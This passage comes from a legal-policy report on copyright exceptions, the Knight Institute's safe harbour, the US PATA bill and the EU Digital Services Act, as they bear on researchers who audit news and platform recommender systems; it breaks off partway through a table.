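Both exceptions require lawful access. Under recital 14, one of the Directive's explanatory paragraphs, a university has lawful access to open-access material, content that is free for anyone to read online, and anything it subscribes to, including newspapers. The US exemption for text mining is stricter, because the university must own a copy or hold a permanent licence.

Content that anyone can access for free may still come from an unlawful source. Tatiana-Eleni Synodinou and Giorgos Vrakas, in Geiger and Jütte's collection, give the example of an open database of copyrighted e-books on the dark web. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exception for private copying does not apply to copies from an unlawful source. It made no difference whether the user knew the source was unlawful. If courts applied the same rule to mining, a university could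 infringe copyright by mining content it believed was lawful. Synodinou and Vrakas suggest treating free content as lawful unless it is obviously illegal.

News auditors could easily run into this problem. News Media Europe complains of websites that copy paywalled articles and republish them without permission. A team that used those copies to fill gaps in its own collection would take a real legal risk, even under the more generous rule that Synodinou and Vrakas propose.

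Lawful access plainly covers a front page that everyone can see, but it is less clear whether it covers a personalised page behind a login when the researcher's account belongs to an invented reader. Recital 14 refers to "other lawful means" of access without listing them, and a newspaper could argue that it admitted the account only because of the false name. A safer design would use a real subscription for each account, in a team member's name, although this limits how many readers the team can simulate.

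### Contract terms and technical barriers

Article 7 makes any contract term contrary to Article 3 unenforceable. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* adds that publishers cannot use the lawful-access condition to rule out research mining in their terms. So a newspaper that sells a university a subscription cannot enforce a clause that bans text mining, and the same should apply to a scraping ban on a free site. US auditors have no comparable protection, because an exemption from section 1201 does not block contract claims.

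This protection does not cover every term that hinders an auditor. A newspaper could probably still enforce a rule against false names or shared passwords, because such a rule does not prohibit mining.

Article 7 may also affect data-sharing agreements. If a publisher gives a university a set of articles on condition that it deletes them when the project ends, that condition arguably conflicts with the university's right to keep copies for verification. A clause that lets the publisher read the draft paper would remain enforceable, because Article 3 does not deal with how researchers publish their findings.

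EU law, like US law, prohibits circumventing digital locks, and Article 3 does not exempt researchers from that ban. Publishers may choose how to give researchers access, but if they do nothing, the member state must take "appropriate measures" to make the exception usable. Under the 2001 directive, this duty does not cover works that a publisher supplies on demand under agreed contract terms, but Article 7 removes that limit for research mining.

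This guarantee is strong on paper but slow to enforce. A team studying an election cannot wait for a government to intervene, and the front pages it fails to collect in the meantime may no longer be available.

The Directive also lets publishers protect the security and integrity of their systems, for example by checking IP addresses or requiring a login, but these measures must go no further than that purpose requires. A cap on requests per minute looks easy to justify. A bot-blocker that shuts out a university's scraper however slowly it runs is harder to justify as a security measure, but the university would have to win that argument first and could not get around the block by disguising its bots as human visitors.

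### Audits with a publisher as a partner

Auditors often need a publisher's cooperation, which may affect whether they qualify for the exception. Article 2 defines a research organisation as a university, research institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or education that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. A body does not qualify if a company has decisive influence over it and can therefore get preferential access to its results. The Digital Services Act uses the same definition for its own right of access.

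The exclusion is fairly narrow, because Recital 12 describes decisive influence as control that comes from a structural position, such as being a shareholder or member. A newspaper group that pays for one audit at a large university has no such control over the university, even if the group's engineers work on the project and see the results early. The exclusion would probably apply to a media institute that the group had founded, if the group controlled the institute's board and saw its results first. The group's own data team would not qualify as a research organisation, since it belongs to a company whose main business is news.

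The Directive treats a public broadcaster's archive as a cultural heritage institution, so the archive could mine its own holdings for research without a university partner.

The Directive encourages partnerships, and under recital 11 research organisations can rely on private partners to carry out the mining, including with the partners' technology. A publisher that is nervous about handing over articles from news agencies might prefer to run the university's analysis on its own servers and pass on only the results. This is legally uncertain, because Article 3 covers copies "made by research organisations", and here the publisher makes them. A careful contract would state that the publisher is acting on the university's behalf.

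Many researchers are more cautious than Article 3 requires. In Geiger and Jütte's collection, Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam reports a 2023 survey of research institutions about work with industry partners. Of the 297 that answered, 39.7% said their researchers at least somewhat frequently avoided protected material in such work because they thought copyright permissions no longer applied. That belief may partly reflect the older research exception, which, unlike Article 3, requires a non-commercial purpose.

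The test in Article 2 concerns who controls the institution, so a university would keep its exception even if a publisher paid for an audit, chose its questions and could veto its publication. This is reasonable for a copyright rule, but a team's right to use Article 3 is therefore no evidence of its independence.

### The Hamburg rulings on LAION

In the leading case on the research exception, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association, for copyright infringement. LAION had built an open dataset of nearly six billion pairs of images and text for AI research, which included one of his photographs. The image came from a stock-photo site whose terms prohibited use by "automated programs" (Bird & Bird, *Long-awaited German judgment by the District Court of Hamburg (Kneschke v. LAION)*).

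The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Robert Kneschke's claim against LAION in September 2024 under the German version of Article 3. The city's Higher Regional Court upheld the dismissal on December 10, 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Robert Kneschke v. LAION* (2025).

Two parts of the reasoning help auditors. First, building a dataset counted as research, even if other people might analyse it later. Audits often involve months of scraping before anyone tests a hypothesis, so a rule that protected only the final analysis would be of little use. Second, the appeal court applied the exception even though commercial AI developers might use the dataset. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that this was because these companies had no decisive influence over LAION. By the same logic, a university should not lose its exception because a newspaper, or one of its competitors, later profits from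 an audit.

The LAION rulings do not show that a university may publish a collection of full articles, because LAION's dataset contained links to images rather than the images themselves.

The appeal court also considered the opt-out under Article 4, which the lower court had not relied on. It held that a plain-language reservation was not sufficient, as heise online's *AI Training* reports. If that ruling stands, it would help auditors outside universities, because it would defeat opt-outs that appear only in a website's terms. News Media Europe argues instead that the law must recognise plain-language reservations, especially for publishers with limited technical means. Recital 18 gives this view some support, since it lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means of opting out.

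Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the dispute on September 3, 2026 (Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) announced the hearing). The decision is due on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### Like Company v Google

The first case on generative AI before the EU's Court of Justice concerns news articles. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot's use of its articles. A Budapest court asked the Court of Justice whether the Article 4 exception covers training AI models on press articles, and whether the chatbot's answers infringe the press publishers' right. Hengeler Mueller, the law firm representing Google, reports that the Court's Grand Chamber heard the case on March 10, 2026.

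Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on November 3. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), he considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He added that the mining exception generally permits AI training. In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. His opinion proposes a solution to the judges but does not bind them, and they have yet to rule.

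If the mining exception is broad enough for training a large language model, it should easily cover a program that sorts articles by topic. Auditors would also benefit from Szpunar's view that the press publishers' right protects a publication's particular form of expression and not the facts in it. On that view, an auditor could safely report that a newspaper published 212 stories about migration in a month, with a short summary of each, if the report did not reuse so much of the articles' wording that nobody needed to read the originals.

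Szpunar's treatment of technical barriers is less reassuring for researchers. In his view, whether a chatbot's copying infringes depends partly on whether it reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting around effective technical measures. He gives a paywall as an example, but according to the Court's press release the category also includes measures designed to stop extraction, which could cover a bot-blocker like Google's SearchGuard. Szpunar was discussing a commercial chatbot, and Article 3 limits publishers' security measures, so the answer might differ for a university. However, the Court has not yet drawn that distinction, and a research team that disguised its scrapers as human readers would be relying on it.

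### The case for a general research exception

Some scholars think mining is too small a part of research to have its own exception. In Geiger and Jütte's collection, Senftleben argues for a mandatory exception covering scientific research in general. Research that does not count as mining depends on the older, optional exception. Member states have adopted different versions of it, so the same study may be lawful in one country and an infringement in another. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception covers all research or only "illustration" in research. Researchers must also show a non-commercial purpose, and contract terms can override the exception.

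Senftleben's proposal has several parts that would help auditors:

- It would be enough for one partner in an international project to have a subscription to the material.
- Collaborations with companies would clearly qualify.
- Publishers could not override the exception by contract.
- Researchers could circumvent a technical barrier themselves if the publisher failed to make the exception usable.

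The last of these would address the delay that makes Article 7 a poor remedy for time-sensitive audits. A general exception might also allow teams to exchange scraped articles, if it covered sharing as well as copying.

In the 2023 survey, 47.8% of the 500 research institutions that answered strongly favoured an open-ended exception, and another 33.6% rather favoured one. Among commercial publishers, 75.7% did not support one at all. These were scientific publishers, and few responded, so their answers are only a rough guide to what newspapers think. Of the 473 researchers who answered, 59.6% had been unable to reach protected material online because of a paywall or similar barrier.

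### The publishers' case for tighter control

News Media Europe, which represents more than 2,700 news brands through associations in 13 countries, asked the Commission in June 2026 not to broaden Article 3. It accepts that researchers need data but fears that AI companies will use universities and libraries to obtain content they would otherwise have to license.

Its main example is the Estonian Language Institute, a state research body. According to the submission, the institute built a collection of about four billion words without asking publishers, made it publicly available and sent it to several recipients, including Meta. Estonian universities have also sought access to the copies that the law requires publishers to deposit with the national library. The universities plan to release the resulting language models free of charge, for any use.

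Publishers have little income to fall back on if licensing fails. News Media Europe cites an estimate that publishers in a country of five million people might together receive about €1.25 million a year from agreements with both Google and Microsoft over the press publishers' right. After costs, that could be as little as €1,000 per title. A market for AI licences could be worth much more, but only if developers cannot get the same articles free.

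The Estonian example supports enforcement more than it supports a narrow exception. Article 3 already permits only copying and extraction, so it does not protect an institute that distributes full articles. Publishers can reply that a lawsuit does little good once the articles are in circulation. In the LAION rulings, courts counted a dataset as research even though it was open to commercial users, which gives publishers another reason to worry. On AI training, publishers rely on the "three-step test", which confines exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rightholder. Szpunar concluded that this test does not require a narrower reading of the mining exception, so publishers have lost that argument for now.

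Audits threaten publishers' income much less than language models do, because a university's table of how often the front page covered each party does not give readers a reason to cancel their newspaper subscriptions. A general exception could let researchers share articles with each other but forbid them to pass the articles to AI developers, which would address most of the publishers' concern.

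News Media Europe wants the results and other outputs of research under Article 3 to stay within scientific use unless publishers license them for the market. The proposal is aimed at AI models, but if applied literally, it could also stop a competing newspaper or a consultancy from using an audit without a licence from publishers.

### Articles without readers

Under Article 3, a university can archive everything a newspaper published, work out which topics and viewpoints it covered, and copy the front page that any visitor sees. But it cannot tell what the recommender showed to a particular reader, because that information is in the impression log. The newspaper keeps the log on its own systems, where the university has no lawful access to it. A broader research exception would not change this unless it came with a duty to disclose the log.

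The exceptions also give auditors little help with ranking code. Article 3 makes no exception to the rights in computer programs. Article 4 does, but only for software that the auditor can lawfully access and whose owner has not opted out. In practice, that means code a company has chosen to release, as X did, and the release licence will often permit the copying anyway.

The exceptions also leave researchers' duties under the GDPR in place, as recital 85 of the Directive confirms.

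The exceptions give almost no protection to a firm that wants to share data with researchers. If a newspaper sends a university its log with the articles attached, Article 3 protects the copies the university makes. It does not clearly protect the newspaper against a claim by a news agency whose text it passed on, and it gives no defence against a reader's privacy complaint. The Brazilian portal G1, which withheld its articles from researchers because of licensing problems, would have had much the same difficulty under EU law.

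Copyright deals can distort what an audit measures. Furgał points out in Geiger and Jütte's collection that platforms choose which publishers to pay under Article 15, and that articles from publishers without a deal may disappear from their services. Small outlets are the most likely to be affected. An auditor who finds that an aggregator rarely shows local newspapers might blame the ranking system when the cause is a missing licence. The agreements are private, and nobody keeps a full list of them.

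Publishers want some of the same data as auditors. News Media Europe objects that platforms will not provide reliable figures on impressions and clicks for press content. Belgium has passed a law to help with this. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises Szpunar's advice, in an opinion of November 19, that a member state may require online services to give publishers the information they need to work out a fair payment. Publishers would have to keep this information confidential, so they could not simply pass it on to a university.

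## The US proposals to protect researchers who study platforms

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which litigates free-speech cases, has drafted a legal immunity for researchers and journalists who scrape platforms, run test accounts or gather donated data. A group of senators included it in a broader bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA), which would also require large platforms to give data to approved researchers. Congress has not passed the bill.

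The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) comes closer than any copyright rule to protecting a firm from liability for sharing data, because it would bar lawsuits that arise solely from handing the data over. But it would apply only to large platforms built around their users' posts, so it would not protect newspapers or news aggregators.

### The Knight Institute's argument

*A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022), a Knight Institute white paper by Alex Abdo and four co-authors, argues that much of what the public knows about social media comes from methods that platforms forbid. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook that excluded people with an "affinity" for African-Americans, Asian-Americans or Hispanic people. The Markup, another newsroom, paid Facebook users to browse with software that recorded what they saw, and found that Facebook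 was still recommending political groups after it had committed to stop. A project called TheirTube used six accounts with different political leanings to compare the videos that YouTube recommended to each.

Facebook's terms of service prohibit automated data collection without the company's permission and accounts created only for research. They also prohibit users from helping others do these things, and are written to bind people even after they close their accounts. The Institute reports that researchers have weakened or abandoned projects for fear of lawsuits. It does not estimate how many, and abandoned projects are hard to count.

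The Institute gives several reasons not to depend on the data that platforms provide. CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking posts, showed how many people had reacted to a post but not how many had seen it, so a news auditor could not use it to tell how widely the feed had distributed a story. After journalists used CrowdTangle for critical stories, Facebook broke up the team that had built it. Social Science One, a project to share data with academics, took almost two years to deliver its first Facebook data, and Facebook later admitted that the dataset contained major errors.

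The best of these reasons is that somebody has to check the official data. Researchers can discover that a platform's dataset is incomplete only by comparing it with data the platform did not supply. A legal right to company data would make outside collection more useful, because researchers would have more official data to check.

In 2018 the Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbour to its terms. It would have covered scraping and research accounts in public-interest projects that protected users' privacy. Facebook considered the request for months, then refused, saying it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of these tools. The worry was reasonable. Earlier that year, the public had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through an app built by a university researcher.

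The Institute replies that the law already draws such distinctions. US health privacy law, for example, lets medical researchers use patients' records, sometimes without consent. The comparison is imperfect, because a review board normally has to approve any use of records without consent in advance, and the Institute's proposal includes no such approval.

### The NYU Ad Observatory dispute

Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran a browser plug-in called Ad Observer. Volunteers who installed it donated copies of the advertisements Facebook showed them, along with limited, anonymous information about how advertisers had targeted them, to a project called the Ad Observatory. The NYU team found that Facebook's archive of political advertisements, which the company described as comprehensive, was missing tens of thousands of them.

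In the autumn of 2020, Facebook sent the researchers a cease-and-desist letter, citing its ban on automated collection. They kept the plug-in running. In August 2021, the company suspended their accounts, which also cut off their access to CrowdTangle and the research interface for the advertising archive.

Facebook defended the suspension as a privacy measure and pointed to its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. Within days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, objected in a letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the settlement did not prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

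Levine's letter answered the legal excuse but did not establish that the plug-in was safe. Platforms have good reason to be wary of software that reads people's feeds, because it can also read other people's posts. Here the volunteers had consented, and the plug-in was collecting advertisements, according to the Knight Institute, which represented Edelson and McCoy in the dispute. If so, the risk to privacy looks small.

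Facebook disrupted the research without suing anyone. A law that only barred lawsuits would have removed the threat in Facebook's letter, but the company could still have closed the accounts.

### How much legal risk remains

Courts have reduced the risk under computer-misuse law. Contract law is still a real danger for any researcher who logs in.

*Sandvig v. Barr* began with academics who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by posing as invented employers and job seekers. Justice Department testimony had indicated that the department could prosecute people for breaching a website's terms even if they did very little harm. In 2020 the court ruled that such a breach is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the ruling came from a single trial court and did not stop websites from suing for breach of contract.

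A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the Act nationwide. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Court held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was allowed to use the database, despite his improper purpose. It described access as a gate that is either up or down. On this view, a researcher who is allowed to open a page probably commits no offence by having a program read it.

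But the Court did not decide whether a contract can close off access or only a technical barrier can. The Institute points out that a platform could reword "do not scrape" as "you may not enter if you scrape". It also considers the law unclear on three things that running test accounts can involve: bypassing a CAPTCHA, exceeding a request limit, and opening an account under a false name.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* shows the risk of relying too heavily on the computer-misuse rulings. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of them to employers. In 2022, after *Van Buren*, a federal appeals court again found that scraping public profiles probably did not violate the Act, even though LinkedIn had told hiQ to stop. Later that year, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and having contractors use fake profiles. hiQ accepted a $500,000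 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

Scrapers who stay logged out have done better in court. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, the court ruled that Meta's terms did not govern logged-out scraping, even though Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, had once held accounts.

In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a California judge dismissed X's contract claims over scraped posts because they conflicted with federal copyright law. Users own the copyright in their posts, and X was in effect trying to use its terms to create a private copyright of its own. A newspaper that owns the copyright in its articles, by contrast, could sue for infringement directly. Other courts may disagree about how far copyright law displaces contracts.

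*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* (2024) is the case that most resembles an audit. The centre had scraped posts for reports on hate speech, and X sought millions of dollars for advertising it lost after the reports appeared. The judge dismissed the case, finding that X wanted to punish the centre for what it had published, and X appealed. The ruling makes it hard for a platform to use a contract claim to recover money lost to bad publicity, but it does not rule out a claim for damage caused by the collection itself, such as overloaded servers.

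A team that agrees to a platform's terms and then logs in through 40 fake reader accounts still risks a claim for breach of contract. The platform might struggle to prove financial loss, but it could seek a court order to stop the project, and few academics can afford to contest that in court.

### The Institute's proposed immunity

The Institute's 2022 draft would bar all civil claims and criminal liability against anyone for collecting certain information from a platform. The conditions are as follows:

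- The person scrapes the information, receives it from users who donate it, or uses research accounts.
- The information is publicly available or concerns advertisements. Information can count as public even if people must log in to see it, and the FTC could add further categories.
- The project aims to inform the public about matters of public concern, and nobody uses the information for anything else.
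- The researcher takes reasonable measures to protect users' privacy. FTC rules would restrict the publication of identifying details without consent, except for public officials and public figures.
- No government body receives the information or any service based on it.
- Research accounts take reasonable measures to avoid misleading other users, and the project does not materially burden the platform's systems.

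The immunity depends on the project, so a person can rely on it without a university post or press card. The Institute chose this design partly because "journalist" is hard to define, and partly because it did not want platforms or the government to decide who counts as one. Researchers would judge for themselves whether they qualified and, if a platform sued, would have to prove it in court.

This would suit an election audit, which cannot wait months for approval, but a university's lawyers would have to guess what a judge would later consider "reasonable". The draft gives the FTC 180 days to write rules on privacy, deception and technical burdens, and those rules would largely determine how safe a cautious university felt.

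The problem described in the white paper mainly concerns terms of service and computer-misuse laws, but the draft goes well beyond it. Read literally, a ban on every civil claim for "collecting" would also prevent a news agency from suing over copied articles, or a platform from suing under section 1201 over a bypassed bot-blocker. The Institute wants to protect researchers who overcome technical barriers, but does not explain how the immunity would interact with copyright. A court might hesitate to conclude that Congress had set aside other people's copyright without mentioning it.

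Platforms could keep their technical barriers and build new ones, and would not have to keep a researcher's account open.

The safe harbour's restriction to public information also matters for audits of social media feeds. A volunteer's Facebook feed mixes news stories with posts that friends have shared only with each other. A plug-in that copied the whole feed would collect these private posts, which the safe harbour does not cover. Auditors could design the plug-in to keep the text of public posts but record only the position of private ones. They could then measure how prominently the feed displayed news without reading friends' private posts.

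### How PATA would give researchers data

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced the *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (PATA) with colleagues from both parties in December 2022 and again in June 2023. The two versions (U.S. Senate, 2022; U.S. Senate, 2023) are nearly identical in most places. Both combine the Institute's immunity with a duty to disclose data, which the FTC would administer with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds academic research.

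A request would proceed in this order:

1. A researcher at a US university or non-profit applies to the NSF. The project must be non-commercial, serve the public interest and study activity on a platform. It must also have ethics approval, unless the ethics rules exempt or exclude it.
2. The NSF reviews the project's scientific merit and decides, in consultation with the FTC, which data it needs.
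3. The FTC sets the privacy and security conditions. These may include encryption, removal of identifying details, and records of every keystroke. The FTC also considers whether researchers should work in a secure room or virtual environment.
4. The platform may appeal if it cannot supply the data, if access would create significant security or privacy vulnerabilities, or if the safeguards are too weak.
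5. The platform supplies the data. If it withholds any, the researcher or their institution can ask a federal court for an order or petition the FTC to enforce the duty.
6. Before publication, the FTC checks the analysis for personal information and trade secrets.

The data that PATA requires platforms to supply must be proportionate to the project, and supplying it must be feasible and not unduly burdensome. PATA excludes private messages, biometric information and precise locations, but not impression logs, so an academic could request those logs for a sample of Facebook users.

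The requirement that the data not be "otherwise available" to the researcher could cause trouble for auditors. A platform might argue that a team could learn enough from test accounts or from feeds donated by volunteers. The team would then have to explain that these sources cannot show what the platform's whole audience saw.

A platform could cut off an approved project only if it reasonably believed that the researcher was breaking the safeguards, and it would have to report the decision to the FTC for review. These limits would protect access to the approved data better than the Institute's immunity from suit would, but they would not cover accounts used for outside collection.

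Applicants could not challenge the agencies' approval decisions in court, so a team rejected for bad reasons would have few options. The same rule would prevent a platform from delaying a project by suing over its approval. Researchers at European universities could not apply without a US affiliation, and neither could reporters at commercial newspapers.

PATA would also require regular public disclosures. Platforms would have to publish posts seen by at least 10,000 people, posts spread by major accounts, and a sample of public posts weighted by how often people saw them. Where appropriate, they would also disclose how far their algorithms had recommended or restricted each post. Twice a year, platforms would summarise the signals and goals behind their ranking systems, without having to reveal trade secrets.

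The weighted sample could be very useful for research on news. If posts shown more often are more likely to be included, an auditor can estimate which outlets dominate what people see. The sample would not show which readers saw which outlets, so studying personalisation would still require an impression log. Compelled disclosure on this scale also raises free-speech objections.

### Section 4: the platform's immunity

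Section 4(d) of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA) bars claims under state or federal law "arising solely from the release" of data to approved researchers for an approved project. If Facebook gave a university someone's viewing history under the Act, that person could not sue Facebook in the United States merely for handing it over. Nor could an American news agency sue merely because the data contained its text.

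Because of the word "solely" in PATA, a platform can still be liable for wrongdoing that an audit reveals. For example, a Facebook user could still sue if the audit showed that the company had unlawfully inferred her politics and sold the information, and PATA does not stop her from using the published audit as evidence.

PATA would also stop platforms from refusing a request because the research might prove embarrassing or expensive, since neither is a permitted ground for appeal. A platform might instead look for a reason to call the request infeasible.

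The FTC's role could make platforms more worried about researchers' findings, because the agency enforces consumer-protection law against platforms and would read each analysis before publication. Its review covers only personal information and trade secrets, but PATA does not forbid it from investigating wrongdoing it reads about in a draft. Both versions of PATA prohibit government bodies from seeking the underlying data from the researcher, though an investigator could still request the same records from the platform.

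The immunity for sharing has weak points too:

- It protects only a platform that "complies with the Act". A platform that published its six-monthly ranking report late might arguably lose its protection against an unrelated privacy claim.
- It covers state and federal law only. A European user could still bring a claim under the GDPR.
- Its effect is uncertain if data leaks from a university. The person harmed could argue that her claim arose partly from inadequate security, and so not "solely" from the release.

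### Section 5: an immunity missing from the text

Section 5 of both bills is headed "Obligations and immunity for qualified researchers", but it contains only obligations. Researchers may use the data only for the approved project and must follow the FTC's safeguards. They may not give the data to a third party or try to identify people in it. Anyone who breaks the safeguards intentionally, recklessly or negligently may face civil and criminal enforcement under other laws.

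The lack of protection for those who receive data from a platform is a serious flaw. If a user sued over the release of her data, section 4(d) would protect the platform, but nothing in section 5 would prevent her from suing the university that received it. The separate immunity for researchers who collect data themselves, by scraping, from users or through research accounts, would probably not help, because the platform would have supplied the data.

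The sponsors seem to have intended stronger protection for researchers. A *Washington Post* editorial, quoted in *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026) from Senator Coons's office, praised an early draft for protecting academics as well as companies. Both later texts also refer elsewhere to "immunities" in sections 4 and 5. A short clause in section 5 could provide this protection by barring claims against a researcher who received approved data and followed the safeguards.

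Replication would also be difficult. The FTC would have to let researchers keep enough information for others to recreate the work, but anyone recreating it would need approval from the NSF and the FTC, so an auditor could not simply send a colleague the data.

### PATA's version of the Knight immunity

The immunity for outside data collection is in section 9 of the 2022 bill and section 8 of the 2023 bill. Unlike the right to company data, it covers journalists and people without a university post. It keeps the broad ban on civil claims and criminal liability from the Institute's proposal, along with most of that proposal's conditions.

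The senators changed parts of the Institute's proposal. The FTC would have a year to write its privacy rules, which would have to include measures to avoid collecting, without a person's consent, non-public information that readily identifies them. Donors would have to give explicit consent, and their donation would have to be connected with the project. The senators also left out the Institute's ban on giving the information to government bodies. This makes it easier for an auditor to report a violation to a regulator but weakens a protection against surveillance.

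Under this version, a university could create research accounts on a large social platform, scroll through their feeds with software and record the news stories they received. Accounts that only read posts and followed other accounts would be safest, because an invented person who starts conversations is more likely to mislead other users. The platform could not sue the university for collecting the data if the project met the conditions.

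### The Section 230 penalty

Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing platforms as the publishers of their users' posts. The 2022 version of PATA would have penalised platforms for withholding data by removing this protection in some lawsuits. The FTC or a federal court would first have had to find, in a final order, that the platform had failed to supply data for an approved project. The failure would also have had to be "a direct and substantial contributor" to the harm in the lawsuit.

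Very few claimants could have met the second condition. Suppose a platform withheld records about a feed that promoted dangerous diets, and one of those diets made a teenager ill. Her lawyers would have to show that researchers would have found the problem in the records, and that someone would then have acted in time to help her. The drafting was also careless. It referred to a violation of section 6(a), but the duty to supply data is in section 4(a), and section 6 deals with reports to Congress.

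The 2023 bill dropped the provision. *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act Reintroduced in Senate* (Perrino, 2023) described the changes to the bill as minor, and this one probably made little practical difference. It mattered more politically, because it removed a dispute about Section 230 from a bill about research. The 2023 text also dropped a separate civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, but it still treats failure to supply data as an unfair or deceptive practice, for which the FTC can seek penalties under existing law.

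### Why news publishers fall outside

To count as a platform under PATA, a service must have had at least 50 million monthly users in the United States for most of the past year. An earlier draft, summarised by Senator Coons's office, set the threshold at 25 million. The service must also let people create accounts and post content for others to see, and its main purpose must be to let users interact with each other's content and to show them advertisements.

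A newspaper with a comment section lets readers create accounts and post content, but people mainly visit it for its own journalism, so it would fall outside PATA's definition of a platform even with 50 million monthly readers. Aggregators such as Google News would also fall outside the definition because they select articles from publishers. PATA also requires a platform to be within the FTC's jurisdiction, which generally excludes non-profits.

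PATA therefore could not force a newspaper to share its log, and a newspaper that chose to share one could not use section 4(d). Test accounts on its website would have no protection either. PATA would help academics study how Facebook ranks a newspaper's posts, but not how the newspaper ranks its own articles.

Removing the size threshold would not be enough. Congress would also have to rewrite the definition to include services that recommend professional journalism, then decide whether to impose the disclosure duty on small newsrooms as well. It could extend section 4(d) to publishers that volunteer for an approved project, which would give them some of the protection they need without forcing others to join.

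### The 2025 bill and a narrower alternative

Coons and the Republican senator Bill Cassidy introduced a new version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on December 1, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. PRIA's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, a page on a bill-tracking service, lists no votes on the bill and reports that the threshold is still 50 million users. Supporters include Mozilla, the American Psychological Association and the Knight Institute. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

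Coons has also drafted the researcher's immunity as a standalone measure, in a proposed U.S. Senate amendment to a bill on child sexual exploitation. The amendment creates no duty to share data, and so no immunity for sharing it. But it describes recommender audits more precisely than PATA does, because it expressly covers public information that a platform has "recommended, targeted, or otherwise amplified or de-amplified" to a research account. Pages that anyone can pay to read also count as public.

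The three versions of the immunity for outside collection differ mainly in their scope:

| | Knight Institute's draft | PATA, 2023 | Coons's amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Any digital service that enables public interaction between users | Services built around users' content, with at least 50 million monthly US users | Services built mainly around users' content, of any size |
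| Protection for the researcher | No civil claims or criminal liability for the collection | The same | No claims by the platform or its owner; the collection alone is not unauthorised access |
| Who writes the detailed rules | FTC | FTC | Secretary of Commerce |
| Government access | Researchers may not give the information to government | No specific limit | Government may not force researchers to reveal information about a person it is investigating |

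Only the Institute's draft might apply to a newspaper, because a comment section enables public interaction between users. The newspaper would no doubt argue that the draft is about social media, as its title and the white paper both suggest.

The amendment has the most defensible list of barred claims. It stops the platform from using its terms to block scrutiny, but preserves the legal remedies of people who never agreed to the research, such as a user whose privacy the researcher has violated or a photographer whose work the researcher has copied. Preserving those remedies leaves the researcher with more risk than the Institute's draft would.

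### Safe harbours for AI evaluation

Academics who test AI models have asked companies for similar protection. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed it in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), and many researchers signed an open letter in support. Red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. This can require a tester to break the company's usage rules, for example by asking a chatbot for dangerous instructions.

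The proposal asks AI companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it would avoid suspending good-faith researchers' accounts, using independent reviewers or a fair appeals process. The second commitment addresses the problem Edelson and McCoy had when Facebook suspended their accounts.

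Companies can make these promises without waiting for Congress. Longpre and colleagues reported that OpenAI, after reading an early draft of their paper, had extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety, although they found its scope unclear. Some other companies protected security research but kept the final say on whether a tester had acted in good faith. A researcher whose results embarrassed a company would then depend on that company's judgement, whereas the Knight Institute's draft would leave the decision to a court.

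## The EU's legal right to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to give data to researchers. One route covers data that a platform already displays to the public, and another covers non-public data, which can include the impression logs that auditors most want. PATA, the US bill, would create a similar duty, but the EU's is already law.

The route to non-public data gives a firm a strong defence against complaints about sharing people's data. But by mid-September 2026 no researcher had obtained approval to use the route, and it does not cover newspapers' own websites.

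### The case for compelling firms

Researchers cannot scrape impression logs, and a firm may refuse to share them even if it is fully protected from liability for doing so. The firms with the most to hide have the strongest reason to refuse, so voluntary sharing tends to produce data about the firms that least need auditing.

Experience with voluntary access supports this argument, because platforms have restricted access in ways that immunity from lawsuits would not reverse. Researchers used to depend on the platforms' own initiatives, which limited what they could study, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a European Commission research body. Platforms then cut back those initiatives. Goanta and Iamnitchi, in *If at first you don't succeed*, mention X's high charges for its data interface, Meta's withdrawal of the CrowdTangle tool, and the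 gaps and bugs in TikTok's research interface. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* adds that platforms have restricted access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data.

Forcing platforms to share data has its own drawback, because someone has to decide who gets it. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, platforms handle requests for public data and national regulators decide on requests for non-public data.

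### The two routes

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
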